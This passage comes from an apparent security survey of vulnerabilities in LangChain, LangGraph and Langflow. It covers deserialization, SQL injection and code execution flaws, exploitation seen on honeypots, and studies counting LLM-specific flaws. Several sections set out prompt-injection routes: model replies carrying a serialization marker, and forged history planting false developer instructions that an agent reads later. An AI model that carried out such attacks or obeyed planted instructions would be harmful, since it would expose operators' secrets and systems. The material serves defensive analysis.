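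The possible harm depends on what the loader accepts. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, accepts almost anything, so loading a hostile pickle file can run any command. LangChain's loader accepts only classes from approved packages. The loader LangGraph used for saved states would call any function in any installed Python module until LangChain added restrictions in March 2026.

### CVE-2025-68664: an unescaped marker

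LangChain saves its objects as dictionaries and marks each one with a key named "lc". The functions `dumps` and `dumpd` write this format, and `load` and `loads` read it. In simplified form, they worked like this:

```python
1  def dumps(value):
2      if is_langchain_object(value):
3          return {"lc": 1, **describe(value)}
4      return value
5
6  def loads(data):
7      if "lc" in data:
8          return rebuild(data)
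9      return data
```

The mistake was in line 4, which copied ordinary dictionaries unchanged. An ordinary dictionary can also have a key named "lc", for instance because an attacker put it there. Line 7 treated such a dictionary as one that line 3 had written, and line 8 built whatever object it described. LangChain's fix wraps any ordinary dictionary that contains the key, so that the loader returns it as plain data.

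GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) lists twelve ways an application can be exposed. Some involve loading a file or a shared prompt from a stranger, which a careful developer might avoid. In others, the application loads only data that it saved itself, but that data can include fields that an outsider filled in.

The format has a special entry that stands in for a secret, such as the key to a paid service, so that a program can save an object without writing the secret to disk. The loader then fills in the value from an environment variable, a named setting on the machine. Before the fix, `load` did this by default, so an attacker could name a variable and have its value inserted into the loaded data.

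To exploit this, an attacker would normally have to see the result. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher Yarden Porat reported the flaw, found a way around that. One approved class, for Amazon's Bedrock model service, sends a web request as soon as a program creates an object of that class. An attacker could choose where the request went and have a secret included in it. This method works only if the Amazon package, which contains the Bedrock class, is approved. Cyata lists it as approved, along with partner packages for OpenAI and Anthropic, but GitHub's advisory names only LangChain's own three packages.

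### How a model's reply could carry the marker

LangChain stores data that a provider returns alongside the model's text in fields named `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`. According to GitHub, the most common attack route is to influence these fields through prompt injection. An older version of LangChain's event stream, which reports an agent's progress as it runs, then saves and reloads the fields internally. The attack can therefore work even if the developer never calls `load` and the attacker never sends the application a file.

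Insecure deserialization (CWE-502) is an old type of flaw, but the hostile record can now come from a model that has read an attacker's text. The published evidence for this route is weaker than the evidence for the coding mistake. The example in GitHub's advisory builds the dictionary by hand and calls no model, and Cyata withheld its exploit to give users time to update. Neither document measures how reliably a prompt can get a model to fill those fields as an attacker wants.

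The flaw is also hard to classify under Ma and colleagues' distinction between LLM-in-the-loop flaws and ordinary ones, because replacing the model with a fixed string would stop an attack through response fields but not one through a stranger's document or a shared prompt.

Porat found the flaw by reading code backwards from dangerous operations. He first established what an attacker could do with control over the data that `load` reads, then looked for ways to get that control. The error was a missing line of code in `dumps`, and he says a missing line is much harder to notice than a wrong one. By his account, the error had been there for two and a half years. LangChain paid him $4,000 through huntr, where the project's highest earlier reward was $125.

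A missing line is also a problem for pattern rules, which match code that exists. A taint analyser could do better if someone declared `load` a sink and described how data moves through the event stream. It would also need a library model for `dumps` that depends on the version, because taint passed through the function unchanged before the fix and the function is now meant to act as a sanitizer.

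GitLab's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction* (2025) records the same mistake in LangChain's JavaScript library, under the identifier CVE-2025-68665. There, too, an attacker could extract secrets if the program loaded them from environment variables.

### What the severity ratings assume

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* describes the flaw as allowing remote attackers to run arbitrary code and gives it a score of 9.3. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, gives it 8.2. Despite the different scores, both rate the impacts as high harm to confidentiality, low harm to integrity (how much an attacker can change) and none to availability.

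The scores differ only because Red Hat counts the harm as extending beyond the vulnerable component. Red Hat doesn't explain this choice on its page, but a good reason would be that attackers can use stolen keys to get into other services. Neither rating fits code execution, since an attacker who can run any command can usually change data and shut the program down. If NVD had rated all three impacts as high, its score would have been 9.8, the same as for LLMMathChain in 2023.

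Both ratings assume an application that anyone can reach over a network without an account, and that saves and reloads data an outsider can influence. The high confidentiality rating also fits the old default, under which the loader filled in secrets. To run code, an attacker would also have to make LangChain rebuild a prompt template written in Jinja2, a template language that can run Python, and the application would then have to fill in that template. Cyata suspected that loading the template might be enough to run code, but found no way to make that happen. The numerical ratings therefore match what Cyata demonstrated, while Red Hat's text describes code execution, a possible further step, as the normal result.

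The patch blocks Jinja2 templates by default, stops filling in secrets from environment variables unless the developer asks for it, and narrows the list of classes that `load` accepts.

### The LangGraph chain

LangGraph saves the state after each step as a checkpoint, using a component called a checkpointer. An application can retrieve old checkpoints with `get_state_history()`, for example to show users their past conversations, and can filter them by details such as the user's name.

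Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, published by Check Point Research, combined two flaws in this process. The first, CVE-2025-67644, is in the checkpointer for SQLite, a small database that keeps its data in a file. In simplified form:

```python
1  def list(filter):
2      for name, value in filter.items():
3          where.append(f"json_extract(metadata, '$.{name}') = ?")
4          params.append(value)
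5      for row in database.run(build_query(where), params):
6          yield deserialize(row.checkpoint)
```

The question mark in line 3 protects the filter's value by making it a parameter, but the same line copies the field name directly into the query text. Anyone who can choose the field name can therefore change the query, which is ordinary SQL injection.

Line 6 makes this more serious than a data leak because it rebuilds Python objects from whatever the query returns. SQL lets a query add rows to its results that aren't stored in any table, so an attacker could have the database return a made-up checkpoint without writing anything to it.

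The second flaw, CVE-2026-28277, is in how LangGraph deserializes checkpoints. It stores them in msgpack, a binary format that lets programs define their own data types. For one such type, LangGraph read a module name, a function name and an argument, then called the function with that argument. A forged checkpoint could name a function that runs system commands.

GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026) presents the second flaw as much less urgent. It says that an attacker first needs privileged access to write to the checkpoint store, and that LangGraph's maintainers knew of no practical way to exploit existing deployments. Porat's chain needs no such access. The two accounts agree only for people who had installed the fix for the SQL injection, which LangChain released in December 2025, three months before the msgpack advisory. On a server with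 the older SQLite package, the chain was still practical.

GitHub also rates the two flaws separately. GitHub's *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025) scores the first at 7.3 and assumes a local attacker with some privileges. GitHub rates the second as moderate and assumes an attacker with high privileges. Neither rating shows that one web request could combine the two flaws and run code on the server.

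### Which LangGraph deployments were exposed

The chain worked only if a team ran LangGraph on its own server, used the SQLite checkpointer, and offered a history function that let users choose the names of the filter fields. It did not work against applications that let users choose only the values or that fixed the whole filter in their code. It also did not affect LangChain's hosted service, LangSmith Deployment, which uses PostgreSQL and does not let customers install a different checkpointer.

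These conditions probably exclude many installations. Porat cites more than 50 million monthly downloads of LangGraph, but that figure doesn't show how many applications pass a user's filter to the history function. GitHub says that people who can choose filter names probably already have legitimate access to the checkpoint database. That argument is somewhat persuasive for the SQL injection alone, though GitHub concedes that the flaw can break the separation between users' data. It is much weaker for the chain, because permission to read a conversation history doesn't usually include permission to run commands on the server.

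In MITRE's entries *CVE-2025-67644* and *CVE-2026-28277*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of either flaw. It made those assessments in December 2025 and March 2026, before Porat published the chain in June.

GitHub lists LangGraph 1.0.10 as patched against the second flaw, but by default that version still rebuilds unregistered types and only logs a warning. To block them, a developer has to turn on a strict mode or supply a list of permitted types. A dependency scanner would pass version 1.0.10 whether or not the developer had done so. According to the description in MITRE's entry, however, no patch is publicly known.

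Check Point groups a third flaw, CVE-2026-27022, with these two. It affects a checkpointer for Redis, a fast database often used for temporary data. Kodem Security's *CVE-2026-27022* identifies the affected package as the JavaScript one. That package copied the names and values of filter fields into a search query without escaping special characters, so an attacker could widen the search to every conversation in the database and read other users' data. Kodem Security's page does not describe any code execution, and the flaw's score is 6.5. Express Computer reported that the chain leading to code execution affects deployments with SQLite or Redis, but Porat demonstrated it only for SQLite.

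### What an analyser would make of the chain

Line 3 of the checkpointer builds a database query by inserting a variable into text, a textbook mistake that a pattern rule would flag. The same rule would flag the places where LangGraph inserted a limit on the number of results into a query. Porat reported those too, because Python doesn't enforce declared types and the "number" could be text. LangChain parameterized the limit but did not count the old code as a vulnerability. A team that had dismissed such alerts as noise could easily have dismissed the important alert for line 3 with them.

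Taint analysis has a different problem because the flaw spans two codebases. LangGraph's own code contains no web request, so an analyser that scans the library and accepts only web requests as sources finds no source. The application contains the request but not the query, so an analyser that scans only the application needs a library model that lists the filter of `get_state_history()` as a sink. To be accurate, the model would have to cover only the filter's names, because LangGraph handled the values safely.

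In the msgpack flaw, the code looks up a function at run time using a name taken from the stored data. This pattern is less familiar because the code calls no function known to be dangerous, such as `exec` or `pickle.loads`. A rule could flag every call to a function chosen by stored data, but it would also flag the many frameworks that load plug-ins this way.

Porat reports that other researchers independently found both flaws in November and December 2025. This suggests that someone who read the persistence code closely had a good chance of noticing them.

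### Cached results and older loading paths

CVE-2026-27794 is in LangGraph's cache, which stores the results of steps so an agent doesn't have to repeat them. If msgpack could not save a value, the cache used pickle instead. This fallback was on by default in the cache but off in LangGraph's checkpointers. GitHub's *LangGraph* (2026) stresses that caching is off unless a developer enables it, and that an attacker must be able to write to the cache to exploit the flaw.

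Zero Day Initiative's *LangChain LangGraph BaseCache Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) credits three of the organization's own researchers, who reported the flaw in December 2025. It gives a score of 8.1 and assumes that an attacker needs no login, while GitHub gives 6.6 and assumes high privileges. Each assumption holds for some installations, since anyone who can reach a Redis server with no password can write data to it, but only trusted accounts can write to a cache file on a well-maintained machine.

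Any scanner with a rule for `pickle.loads` would find this call. It is harder to tell whether an attacker can reach it, because that depends on a default setting in another file and on how the cache is configured. The checkpointers use the same loading code with the pickle fallback turned off, so a reviewer who checked only them might reasonably have closed the alert.

CVE-2026-44843 shows that the December repair to LangChain was incomplete. The repair narrowed the list of classes that `load` accepts by default, but some older functions could still explicitly use the full list. GitHub's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* (2026) names three affected functions, all of which were among the twelve exposed uses listed in December. One keeps a chat's message history, and the other two stream an agent's progress.

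In this case, the attacker sends JSON to an application that passes it on without checking its structure. An application that first converts the input to plain text is unlikely to be exposed. The update also fixed a bypass of December's escaping of the "lc" key, which Porat and another researcher had reported. An analyst who marked `dumps` as a sanitizer after the December patch would therefore have missed an exploitable path for five months.

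Five people reported the main flaw or something similar. A simple search for calls that request the full list of classes could have found these paths in December, once LangChain knew that the full list was dangerous. Security teams often search for code with the same mistake after a flaw is reported, and static analysis is well suited to this because the pattern to look for is already known.

Red Hat's *LangChain* (2026) titles this flaw "Information disclosure and data integrity compromise" and doesn't mention code execution, although the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability are the same as in December. The CISA assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-44843* records no exploitation as of late May 2026.

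### Files and web addresses

CVE-2026-34070 is a path traversal flaw, like the one in Open WebUI. TechRadar's *'Each vulnerability exposes a different class of enterprise data'* reports that it could expose files, and also covers the "lc" flaw and the SQL injection. In this type of flaw, a program typically takes a path from outside, sometimes joins it to a folder name, and opens the result without checking where it leads. Conventional analysers have long had rules for this pattern.

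CVE-2026-26019 affects a crawler in LangChain's JavaScript library. The crawler follows links from a starting page and was supposed to stay on the same website by default. OSV's *@langchain/community affected by SSRF Bypass in RecursiveUrlLoader via insufficient URL origin validation* (2026) explains that the crawler only compared the beginning of each address as text. If the starting page was `https://example.com`, the crawler would accept a link to `https://example.com.other.net`, which belongs to someone else. The crawler also didn't block private addresses, so a link could send it to a company's internal systems. The flaw has a severity score of 4.1.

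This is server-side request forgery, the same type of flaw as the one in LangChain's APIChain in 2023, but here the attacker only has to put a link on a page that the crawler visits. A taint analyser that treats the text comparison as a sanitizer would miss the flaw, but a rule that matches this comparison would find it without tracking any data.

### Are these simply old web flaws?

By catalogue number, they are. All eight belong to types that existed before language models, and several would look ordinary in any web application.

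| Flaw | Type | What the attacker must control | Familiar code shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68664 | deserialization | a dictionary that the application saves and reloads | no, a missing escape in LangChain's own format |
| CVE-2025-67644 | SQL injection | the name of a filter field | yes |
| CVE-2026-28277 | deserialization | the contents of a checkpoint | partly, a function call chosen by stored data |
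| CVE-2026-27022 | query injection | the name or value of a filter field | yes, in a less common query language |
| CVE-2026-27794 | deserialization | an entry in the cache | yes, `pickle.loads` |
| CVE-2026-44843 | deserialization | structured JSON input | partly, an overly broad setting |
| CVE-2026-34070 | path traversal | the path of a file | yes |
| CVE-2026-26019 | server-side request forgery | a link on a crawled page | yes, a text comparison used as a check |

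A scanner can miss a flaw even when the flaw is of a familiar type. CVE-2025-68664 and the cache flaw are both classed as CWE-502, but a rule for `pickle.loads` finds only the cache flaw. CVE-2025-68664 involves LangChain's own loader, which an analyser needs a library model to recognise. The advisories credit people rather than tools with finding these flaws, but this is weak evidence about scanners, because a person who uses one still gets the credit.

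Check Point argues that old flaws do more damage in agents. Express Computer reports that an agent's server often holds model-provider keys, customer records and access to other company systems. Many web servers do too, so the difference is one of degree. What these servers hold explains why the "lc" flaw could receive a critical score even though Cyata demonstrated only the theft of environment variables.

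The model's effect is clearer at the start and end of the data's path. In CVE-2025-68664, the model gives attackers a new way to reach the flaw, because text on a web page can end up in a field that LangChain later rebuilds as an object. In CVE-2026-44843, an attacker can use the loading flaw to plant a false message in an agent's saved history, including one that appears to contain the developer's standing instructions, and the agent may read it in every later session. Conventional analysis can follow the data as far as the stored history, but its usual list of sinks doesn't include messages that a model will read.

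## Attacks observed on deployed Langflow servers

By August 2026, six Langflow flaws were in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws for which the agency has evidence of attacks. By contrast, CISA recorded no exploitation of the two flaws in Porat's LangGraph chain. Companies that run decoy servers have published what the attackers targeting Langflow did.

### Why Langflow has to run its users' code

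In a Langflow diagram, or flow, each box is a component that does one job, such as sending a prompt to a model. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* of August 5, 2026, Langflow lets users write their own components in Python when the ready-made ones don't meet their needs, and it validates that code during development. IBM acquired Langflow along with the company DataStax.

Langflow represents a flow as structured data, with each component's Python code in one field. To build the flow, the server passes that code to `exec`. Validating a component can also run code, because Python executes parts of a function or class definition as soon as it reads the definition. Langflow has to run submitted code to offer components that its developers didn't write, so its security depends mostly on who can get code to `exec`.

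Some of those people are strangers, because Langflow offers a shareable playground where outsiders can chat with a flow without installing Langflow or having a key. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, published by the security company VulnCheck, suggest that the playground makes owners more likely to put servers on the open internet. The playground also requires some endpoints (server addresses that each accept one kind of request) to work without a login.

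### Two endpoints with the same fault

CVE-2025-3248 was in the endpoint that validates component code, and CVE-2026-33017 was in the one that builds public flows for the playground. In simplified form:

```python
1  def validate(code):
2      exec(definitions(code))
3
4  def build_public(flow_id, data=None):
5      flow = data or load_from_database(flow_id)
6      for node in flow.nodes:
7          exec(node.code)
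```

Before version 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could call `validate`. Langflow's developers fixed this by requiring a login. They could not do the same for `build_public`, because the playground is meant for people without accounts. The mistake there was in line 5, which let a visitor send a complete flow with the request. The server then built that flow instead of the one its owner had saved. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a copy of GitHub's advisory, recommends removing the `data` parameter so that visitors can run only the saved flow.

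The fault came back because the 2025 repair protected only one route to `exec`. The server did not check at line 7 who had supplied the code, so each endpoint leading there needed its own protection. The public endpoint passes its data to a general flow-building function, and its `data` parameter probably came from the version for logged-in users, who are allowed to submit code.

Langflow's automatic login, which is on by default, made both flaws worse. A server with this setting on gives an administrator's token to anyone who requests it. An attacker who found no public flow on such a server could create one. The login requirement added in 2025 probably did little to protect these servers.

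In all of these requests, the executed code (C in Liu and colleagues' formula) is the attacker's own input, so the attacker doesn't have to deceive a model. A playground that returned a fixed string instead of calling a model would have been just as vulnerable.

Conventional analysers already recognise both ends of this path, the web request and `exec`. OSV lists ten steps between them, spread over several files, in which the server turns the request into a graph of objects and later takes the code out of a dictionary. A taint analyser could easily lose track of the data there. One that followed it all the way would also report the endpoint for logged-in users, which is meant to run submitted code. A better query would find endpoints that reach `exec` without requiring a login. Langflow's endpoints declare that requirement in their parameter lists, so an analyst could write such a query,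 and it would cover both flaws. The person who found the second flaw seems to have done something similar by hand, since NVD links to an article with a title that attributes the discovery to "reading the code".

### Later gaps of the same kind

Averlon's *CVE-2026-48519* describes another flaw on the same public route, where a visitor could again supply Python code for a flow's components. Langflow fixed this flaw in version 1.9.2, while NVD lists 1.9.0 as the fix for CVE-2026-33017. Either the earlier fix missed a case or the two reports overlap.

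By August 2026, Langflow had a function to stop public flows from executing code. IBM's *Security Bulletin* of August 24 reports that one public route, which lets other agents call a flow, did not call this function. The flaw, CVE-2026-19286, has a severity score of 9.8, though an attacker could exploit it only if the owner had enabled the feature and published a flow that required no login. In CVE-2026-9131, from the August 5 bulletin, the endpoint for reading public flows also failed to call a helper function, one that removes passwords and keys from a flow before Langflow displays it.

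LangChain's `dumps` also lacked a line of code, but a missing call to a protective function in a public endpoint is easier to search for. Once a project has such a function, a static rule can list the public endpoints and report any that don't call it.

Two more flaws in the August 24 bulletin let logged-in users get around a setting that disables custom components. In one, CVE-2026-19295, a user could put an expression in a field meant to name a data type, and Pydantic, a library for checking data, would evaluate it with `eval`. A rule that looks for `eval` in Langflow's own code would miss this because the call is in a library, as it was in the numexpr version of LLMMathChain. Other IBM bulletins that summer covered flaws in Langflow's MCP features, including one that let logged-in users run system commands.

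IBM's bulletins of August 5 and 24 do not mention attacks. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) reports attacks, but on a separate code-injection flaw, CVE-2026-9198, which attackers can exploit without logging in and which affects default installations of versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0.

### The first two days after the March advisory

Attackers were using CVE-2025-3248 within weeks of its publication on April 7, 2025. CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on May 5 and gave federal agencies until May 26 to act, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025).

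The record for CVE-2026-33017 is more detailed because Sysdig, a cloud security company, set up vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys (honeypots) within hours of the advisory. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) gives this timeline:

| Time after the advisory | What reached the decoys |
|---|---|
| 0 hours (March 17, 20:05 UTC) | GitHub publishes the advisory |
| about 20 hours | automated scans that run a harmless command to confirm the flaw |
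| 21 to 24 hours | custom scripts that list folders, look for credentials and try to install a second program |
| 24 to 30 hours | collection of environment variables, configuration files and secrets |

Each scan ran a command on the server, so the scans were technically already exploitation. Sysdig recorded six source addresses in 48 hours. It thinks the four scanning addresses probably belonged to one operator, and that the other two, which sent data to the same server, probably also shared an operator. All the recorded activity may therefore come from two operators.

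Sysdig says that no public proof of concept existed and that attackers built their exploits from the advisory's description. But OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified 11 minutes after publication, includes a complete working request that the attackers could have copied. The 20 hours are still a useful warning to defenders, but weak evidence of how fast attackers can develop an exploit on their own.

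Faster patching would not have solved the problem either. NVD lists every release through 1.8.2 as affected. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates version 1.9.0 to April 14, four weeks after the advisory and six days after CISA's deadline for federal agencies. If that date is right, careful owners had to block the endpoint or take the server offline until then.

### Twelve exploited flaws

Before 2026, VulnCheck knew of one Langflow flaw that attackers had used. By mid-August 2026, Reiter and colleagues counted twelve:

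| CVE | Type | Score | VulnCheck listing | CISA listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | missing login check | 9.8 | Apr 12, 2025 | May 5, 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | failure to check which website a request came from | 9.4 | Jan 23, 2026 | May 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | loading functionality from an untrusted source | 9.8 | Feb 14, 2026 | Jul 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | code injection | 9.3 | Mar 19, 2026 | Mar 25, 2026 |
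| CVE-2026-21445 | missing login check | 8.8 | Apr 9, 2026 | none |
| CVE-2026-5027 | path traversal | 8.8 | Jun 8, 2026 | none |
| CVE-2026-0769 | `eval` injection | 9.8 | Jun 24, 2026 | none |
| CVE-2026-55255 | access to data through another user's identifier | 8.4 | Jun 26, 2026 | Jul 7, 2026 |
| CVE-2024-37014 | code injection | 9.8 | Aug 1, 2026 | none |
| CVE-2026-9198 | code injection | 9.8 | Aug 4, 2026 | Aug 4, 2026 |
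| CVE-2026-55450 | exposure of sensitive information | 9.3 | Aug 9, 2026 | none |
| CVE-2026-33497 | path traversal | 8.7 | Aug 11, 2026 | none |

All of these types existed before language models. An organization lists a vulnerability when it has enough evidence, which can be long after the first attack. CISA listed CVE-2026-0770 more than five months after VulnCheck did. VulnCheck listed CVE-2026-5027 on June 8, although an attacker had used it to enter one of the company's decoys on May 20.

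That attacker installed remote-control software and ran a program that collected credentials. Another attacker used CVE-2025-3248 to enter a different decoy in April 2026, a year after the fix, and started mining cryptocurrency there in May. In June, this attacker turned off the machine's audit log, used CVE-2026-0769 to install another program, and began looking for more targets.

### Reports from September to November 2026

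In early September, *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) and SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reported attacks using a thirteenth flaw. VulnCheck had seen more than 360 attempts on decoys in the United Kingdom, including searches for secret keys and environment variables. The Zero Day Initiative received a report of the flaw in July 2025 and disclosed it in January 2026.

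CVE-2026-0768 may be the same flaw as CVE-2025-3248, so part of the September wave could be the old attack under another number. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, places the flaw in the code sent to the validation endpoint, the same place as CVE-2025-3248. The sources disagree about the affected versions. *Langflow <=1.2.x*, from the scanning company Pentest-Tools, ends the range just before the version that fixed the 2025 flaw. If that is right, the two are probably the same. SecurityWeek gives 1.4.2 as the last affected version, in which case attackers could still get code to the endpoint after the login requirement, perhaps through automatic login. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* reports that the vendor has not confirmed a fix.

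Later headlines are even harder to match to specific flaws. The title of eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026), published on October 18, does not identify the flaw, since eight of the twelve in the table count as critical. *Langflow OSS <=1.12.2*, also from Pentest-Tools, lists another flaw that lets strangers run code, CVE-2026-93674, published on October 7, but reports no attacks. On October 24, Ferris (2026), in *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow*, reported that the security company Rapid7 had added six Langflow attacks to Metasploit, a toolkit for penetration testers. The worst of these flaws, CVE-2026-10134, has a score of 10.0. The modules make attacks easier but are not evidence that any took place.

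The November reports concern CVE-2025-3248, the oldest of the six flaws CISA lists. According to social media posts that Intruder collected, an attacker exploited it on a VulnCheck decoy to look for AI providers' keys, using an address that Microsoft had linked to a campaign run with AI agents. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits other signs that unpatched servers were still worth attacking 19 months after the flaw was published.

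### What decoys, scans and catalogues can detect

Decoy servers give direct evidence of attacks, including when they happened and what the attackers wanted, but much less evidence about victims. Reiter and colleagues report more than 15,000 successful attempts on their decoys through three of the flaws, but one automated program can make thousands of attempts. Internet scans find servers that someone could attack, but they don't show whether anyone has attacked them.

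Sensors also depend on detection rules. CrowdSec switched on its rule for CVE-2026-33497 on August 3 and saw the first attempt on August 19, eight days after VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited. By the end of August, CrowdSec had counted attempts from 275 addresses, but CISA's catalogue of August 27 still omitted the flaw. Owners who upgraded to fix the flaws CISA did list were protected anyway, because Langflow had fixed CVE-2026-33497 in version 1.7.1, before it fixed the listed CVE-2026-33017 in 1.9.0.

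The flaw lets a stranger read the key that signs Langflow's login tokens. An attacker with the key can forge a token, which makes their later requests look like those of a logged-in user. CrowdSec therefore advises owners to replace the key after upgrading.

The absence of prompt injection from the Langflow attack record is weak evidence that attackers rarely use it. Prompt injection can be even harder to detect. Sysdig recommends rules that detect unexpected shell commands, reads of sensitive files and connections to known attack servers, but an agent that follows a hidden instruction and sends a document through its usual email tool does none of these things. A decoy also has no employees asking an agent to summarize their mail, so a message like the one in EchoLeak would have no effect there. CISA's catalogue lists only flaws with a CVE, so it omits many cases where an agent misused functions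 it was allowed to use.

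## What surveys of published advisories count

Decoy servers record attacks on only a few products, so researchers have counted published flaws across many open-source projects to learn which kinds are common. One study links 18.5% of flaws to language models, another 37.1%, and the figures in a third work out to 1.4%. The shares differ mostly because the researchers chose different projects and defined a flaw specific to language models differently.

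### How the researchers chose their flaws

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) covered the widest range of software in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, which examines open-source tools for building, training and running language-model systems. They searched GitHub for active projects with more than 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) and kept 567. They collected 4,157 records from vulnerability databases, security companies and huntr. After removing duplicates, irrelevant records and anything from before ChatGPT's release, they read the remaining 597 and kept 529 flaws in 77 projects. Only 41 of these flaws were in agent frameworks, while 210 were in chat applications and other front ends.

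*Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, Automated Software Engineering conference, 2025) covers only agent applications, a category in which it includes LangChain and LlamaIndex. The study found 221 flaws in the 50 applications with the most stars. It searched ordinary bug reports as well as CVEs and advisories, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

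Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, started with 295 advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that contained terms such as "llm" or the name of a model or framework. They excluded 35 advisories for packages unrelated to language models and drew a random sample of 100 from the other 260 to label by hand.

Ma and colleagues found 2,888 different flaws in the 230 open-source components listed on huntr, of which their five reviewers kept 116. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 251 flaws from 18 projects to find out whether the same mistake appears in different software.

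### What "specific to language models" means

Wang and colleagues classify 431 of the flaws they counted (81.5%) as traditional and 98 (18.5%) as specific to language-model systems. But only 24 of the 98 involve a model's output. Another 54 involve mishandled files, such as model files, prompt templates and datasets. Sixteen are in platforms for managing models, and four are in software that spreads training over several machines.

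Of the 54 file-handling flaws, 28 are unsafe deserialization when a program loads a model file. Ma and colleagues treat this kind of flaw as ordinary, as with InvokeAI. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws in management platforms come from traditional methods of attack. One of these flaws, a missing permission check, let a user from one organization edit another organization's prompts. Wang and colleagues class it as specific because the data were prompts.

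Shen and colleagues call 82 of the 221 flaws they studied agent-specific, meaning that an attack must involve the model, the handling of prompts, or the component that retrieves documents. In 52 of them, the program passes the model's output to a tool without adequate checks. Seven more are in code that parses the model's reply, and three let a browser run a script that the model wrote. In these 62 flaws, or 28.1% of the 221, the model's output causes the harm.

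The other 20 include some that need no model. LangChain's sitemap loader, for example, reads a website's list of its pages and downloads each one. An attacker who controls the list can add an internal address, and the loader will fetch it.

Ma and colleagues use the narrowest definition, counting a flaw as LLM-in-the-loop only if the attack depends on something the model does. They found 41 such flaws and 75 ecosystem flaws. In 20 of the 41, the software runs code or expressions that the model wrote. In seven it runs queries the model wrote, and another seven involve the model's use of tools. In four the software displays the model's output unsafely, and in three it parses that output unsafely.

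The 75 flaws are probably not a full count. Ma and colleagues dismissed the other 2,772 as unrelated to language models, but Wang and colleagues, who also drew heavily on huntr, found 431 traditional flaws in language-model projects alone. Some of huntr's components are general machine-learning software, which explains part of the gap. Ma and colleagues also needed flaws they could reproduce and test, which may have narrowed the selection further.

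### Why the shares cannot be pooled

| Study | Total | Flaws set apart | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 529 flaws in 77 popular projects | 98 specific to language-model systems | 18.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | the same 529 | 24 that involve model output | 4.5% |
| Shen and colleagues | 221 flaws in 50 agent applications | 82 specific to agents | 37.1% |
| Shen and colleagues | the same 221 | 62 in which model output does the damage | 28.1% |
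| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 flaws in 230 components | 41 LLM-in-the-loop | 1.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | 116 selected flaws | the same 41 | 35.3% |
| Shifat and colleagues | 100 sampled advisories | 18 labelled as prompt injection | 18% |

The same 41 flaws make up 1.4% of everything Ma and colleagues collected and 35.3% of what they selected. Neither figure estimates how common such flaws are in agent frameworks, because the full collection covers a lot of software that never calls a language model, and the 35.3% depends on how many ecosystem flaws the reviewers chose to keep.

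Adding up the rows would also count some flaws more than once, because the studies use many of the same databases and projects. The studies cover different periods. According to Ma and colleagues, the flaws that Wang and colleagues studied date from 2023 and 2024, so they are all older than the advisories in Shifat and colleagues' sample.

The figures for model output are the most comparable, but they still range from 4.5% to 28.1%, probably because the surveys cover different kinds of software. Agent applications are designed to turn model output into actions, which training libraries and document databases mostly don't do. Shen and colleagues' figure is therefore more relevant to assessing an agent framework.

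### What CWE types and the OWASP list leave out

Shifat and colleagues classified their advisories in two ways, first by counting CWE types across all 295. Code injection was the most common with 24, followed by deserialization and one form of command injection with 22 each. They found no new type of coding weakness specific to language models.

Whoever files an advisory picks its label from a catalogue that mostly predates language models. For example, an advisory for spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to a text-processing toolkit, is labelled as code injection. The label correctly describes the fault in the code but does not record that the attack passes through a prompt template. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model is involved, so the researchers had to classify all 133 affected packages by hand.

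CWE labels can also be wrong about the code. Shen and colleagues planned to use them but found that some were missing, some overlapped, and one code-injection flaw was labelled as missing authorization. They relabelled all 221 flaws with 14 types of their own. Code injection was the most common type, with 48 flaws, and had the highest average severity, 9.24.

For their other classification, Shifat and colleagues gave each advisory one or more labels from a list of ten risks in language-model applications by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. In the sample of 100, 44 advisories got the supply-chain label, which covers compromised or flawed dependencies. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more freedom or permissions than is safe, came next with 20, and prompt injection had 18.

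The OWASP labels can describe an attack that a CWE type cannot. Seven advisories involved prompt injection, excessive agency and unsafe handling of output together. In one, an attacker's text shaped the arguments that a model gave to a tool, and the tool passed them unchecked to a command, but the CWE type describes only that last step.

But an OWASP label does not identify the coding mistake. The supply-chain advisories alone involved 37 CWE types, including command injection and missing authentication, and an analyst would need a different rule for each. The supply-chain label also fits almost any flaw in a package that other people install, and GitHub's advisories are about packages. The category's first place on the list may therefore reflect where the researchers looked more than how attackers behave.

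### Flaws that never enter the count

All five studies cover open-source software and count only flaws that somebody found and made public. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a CVE but is outside their scope because Copilot is not open source.

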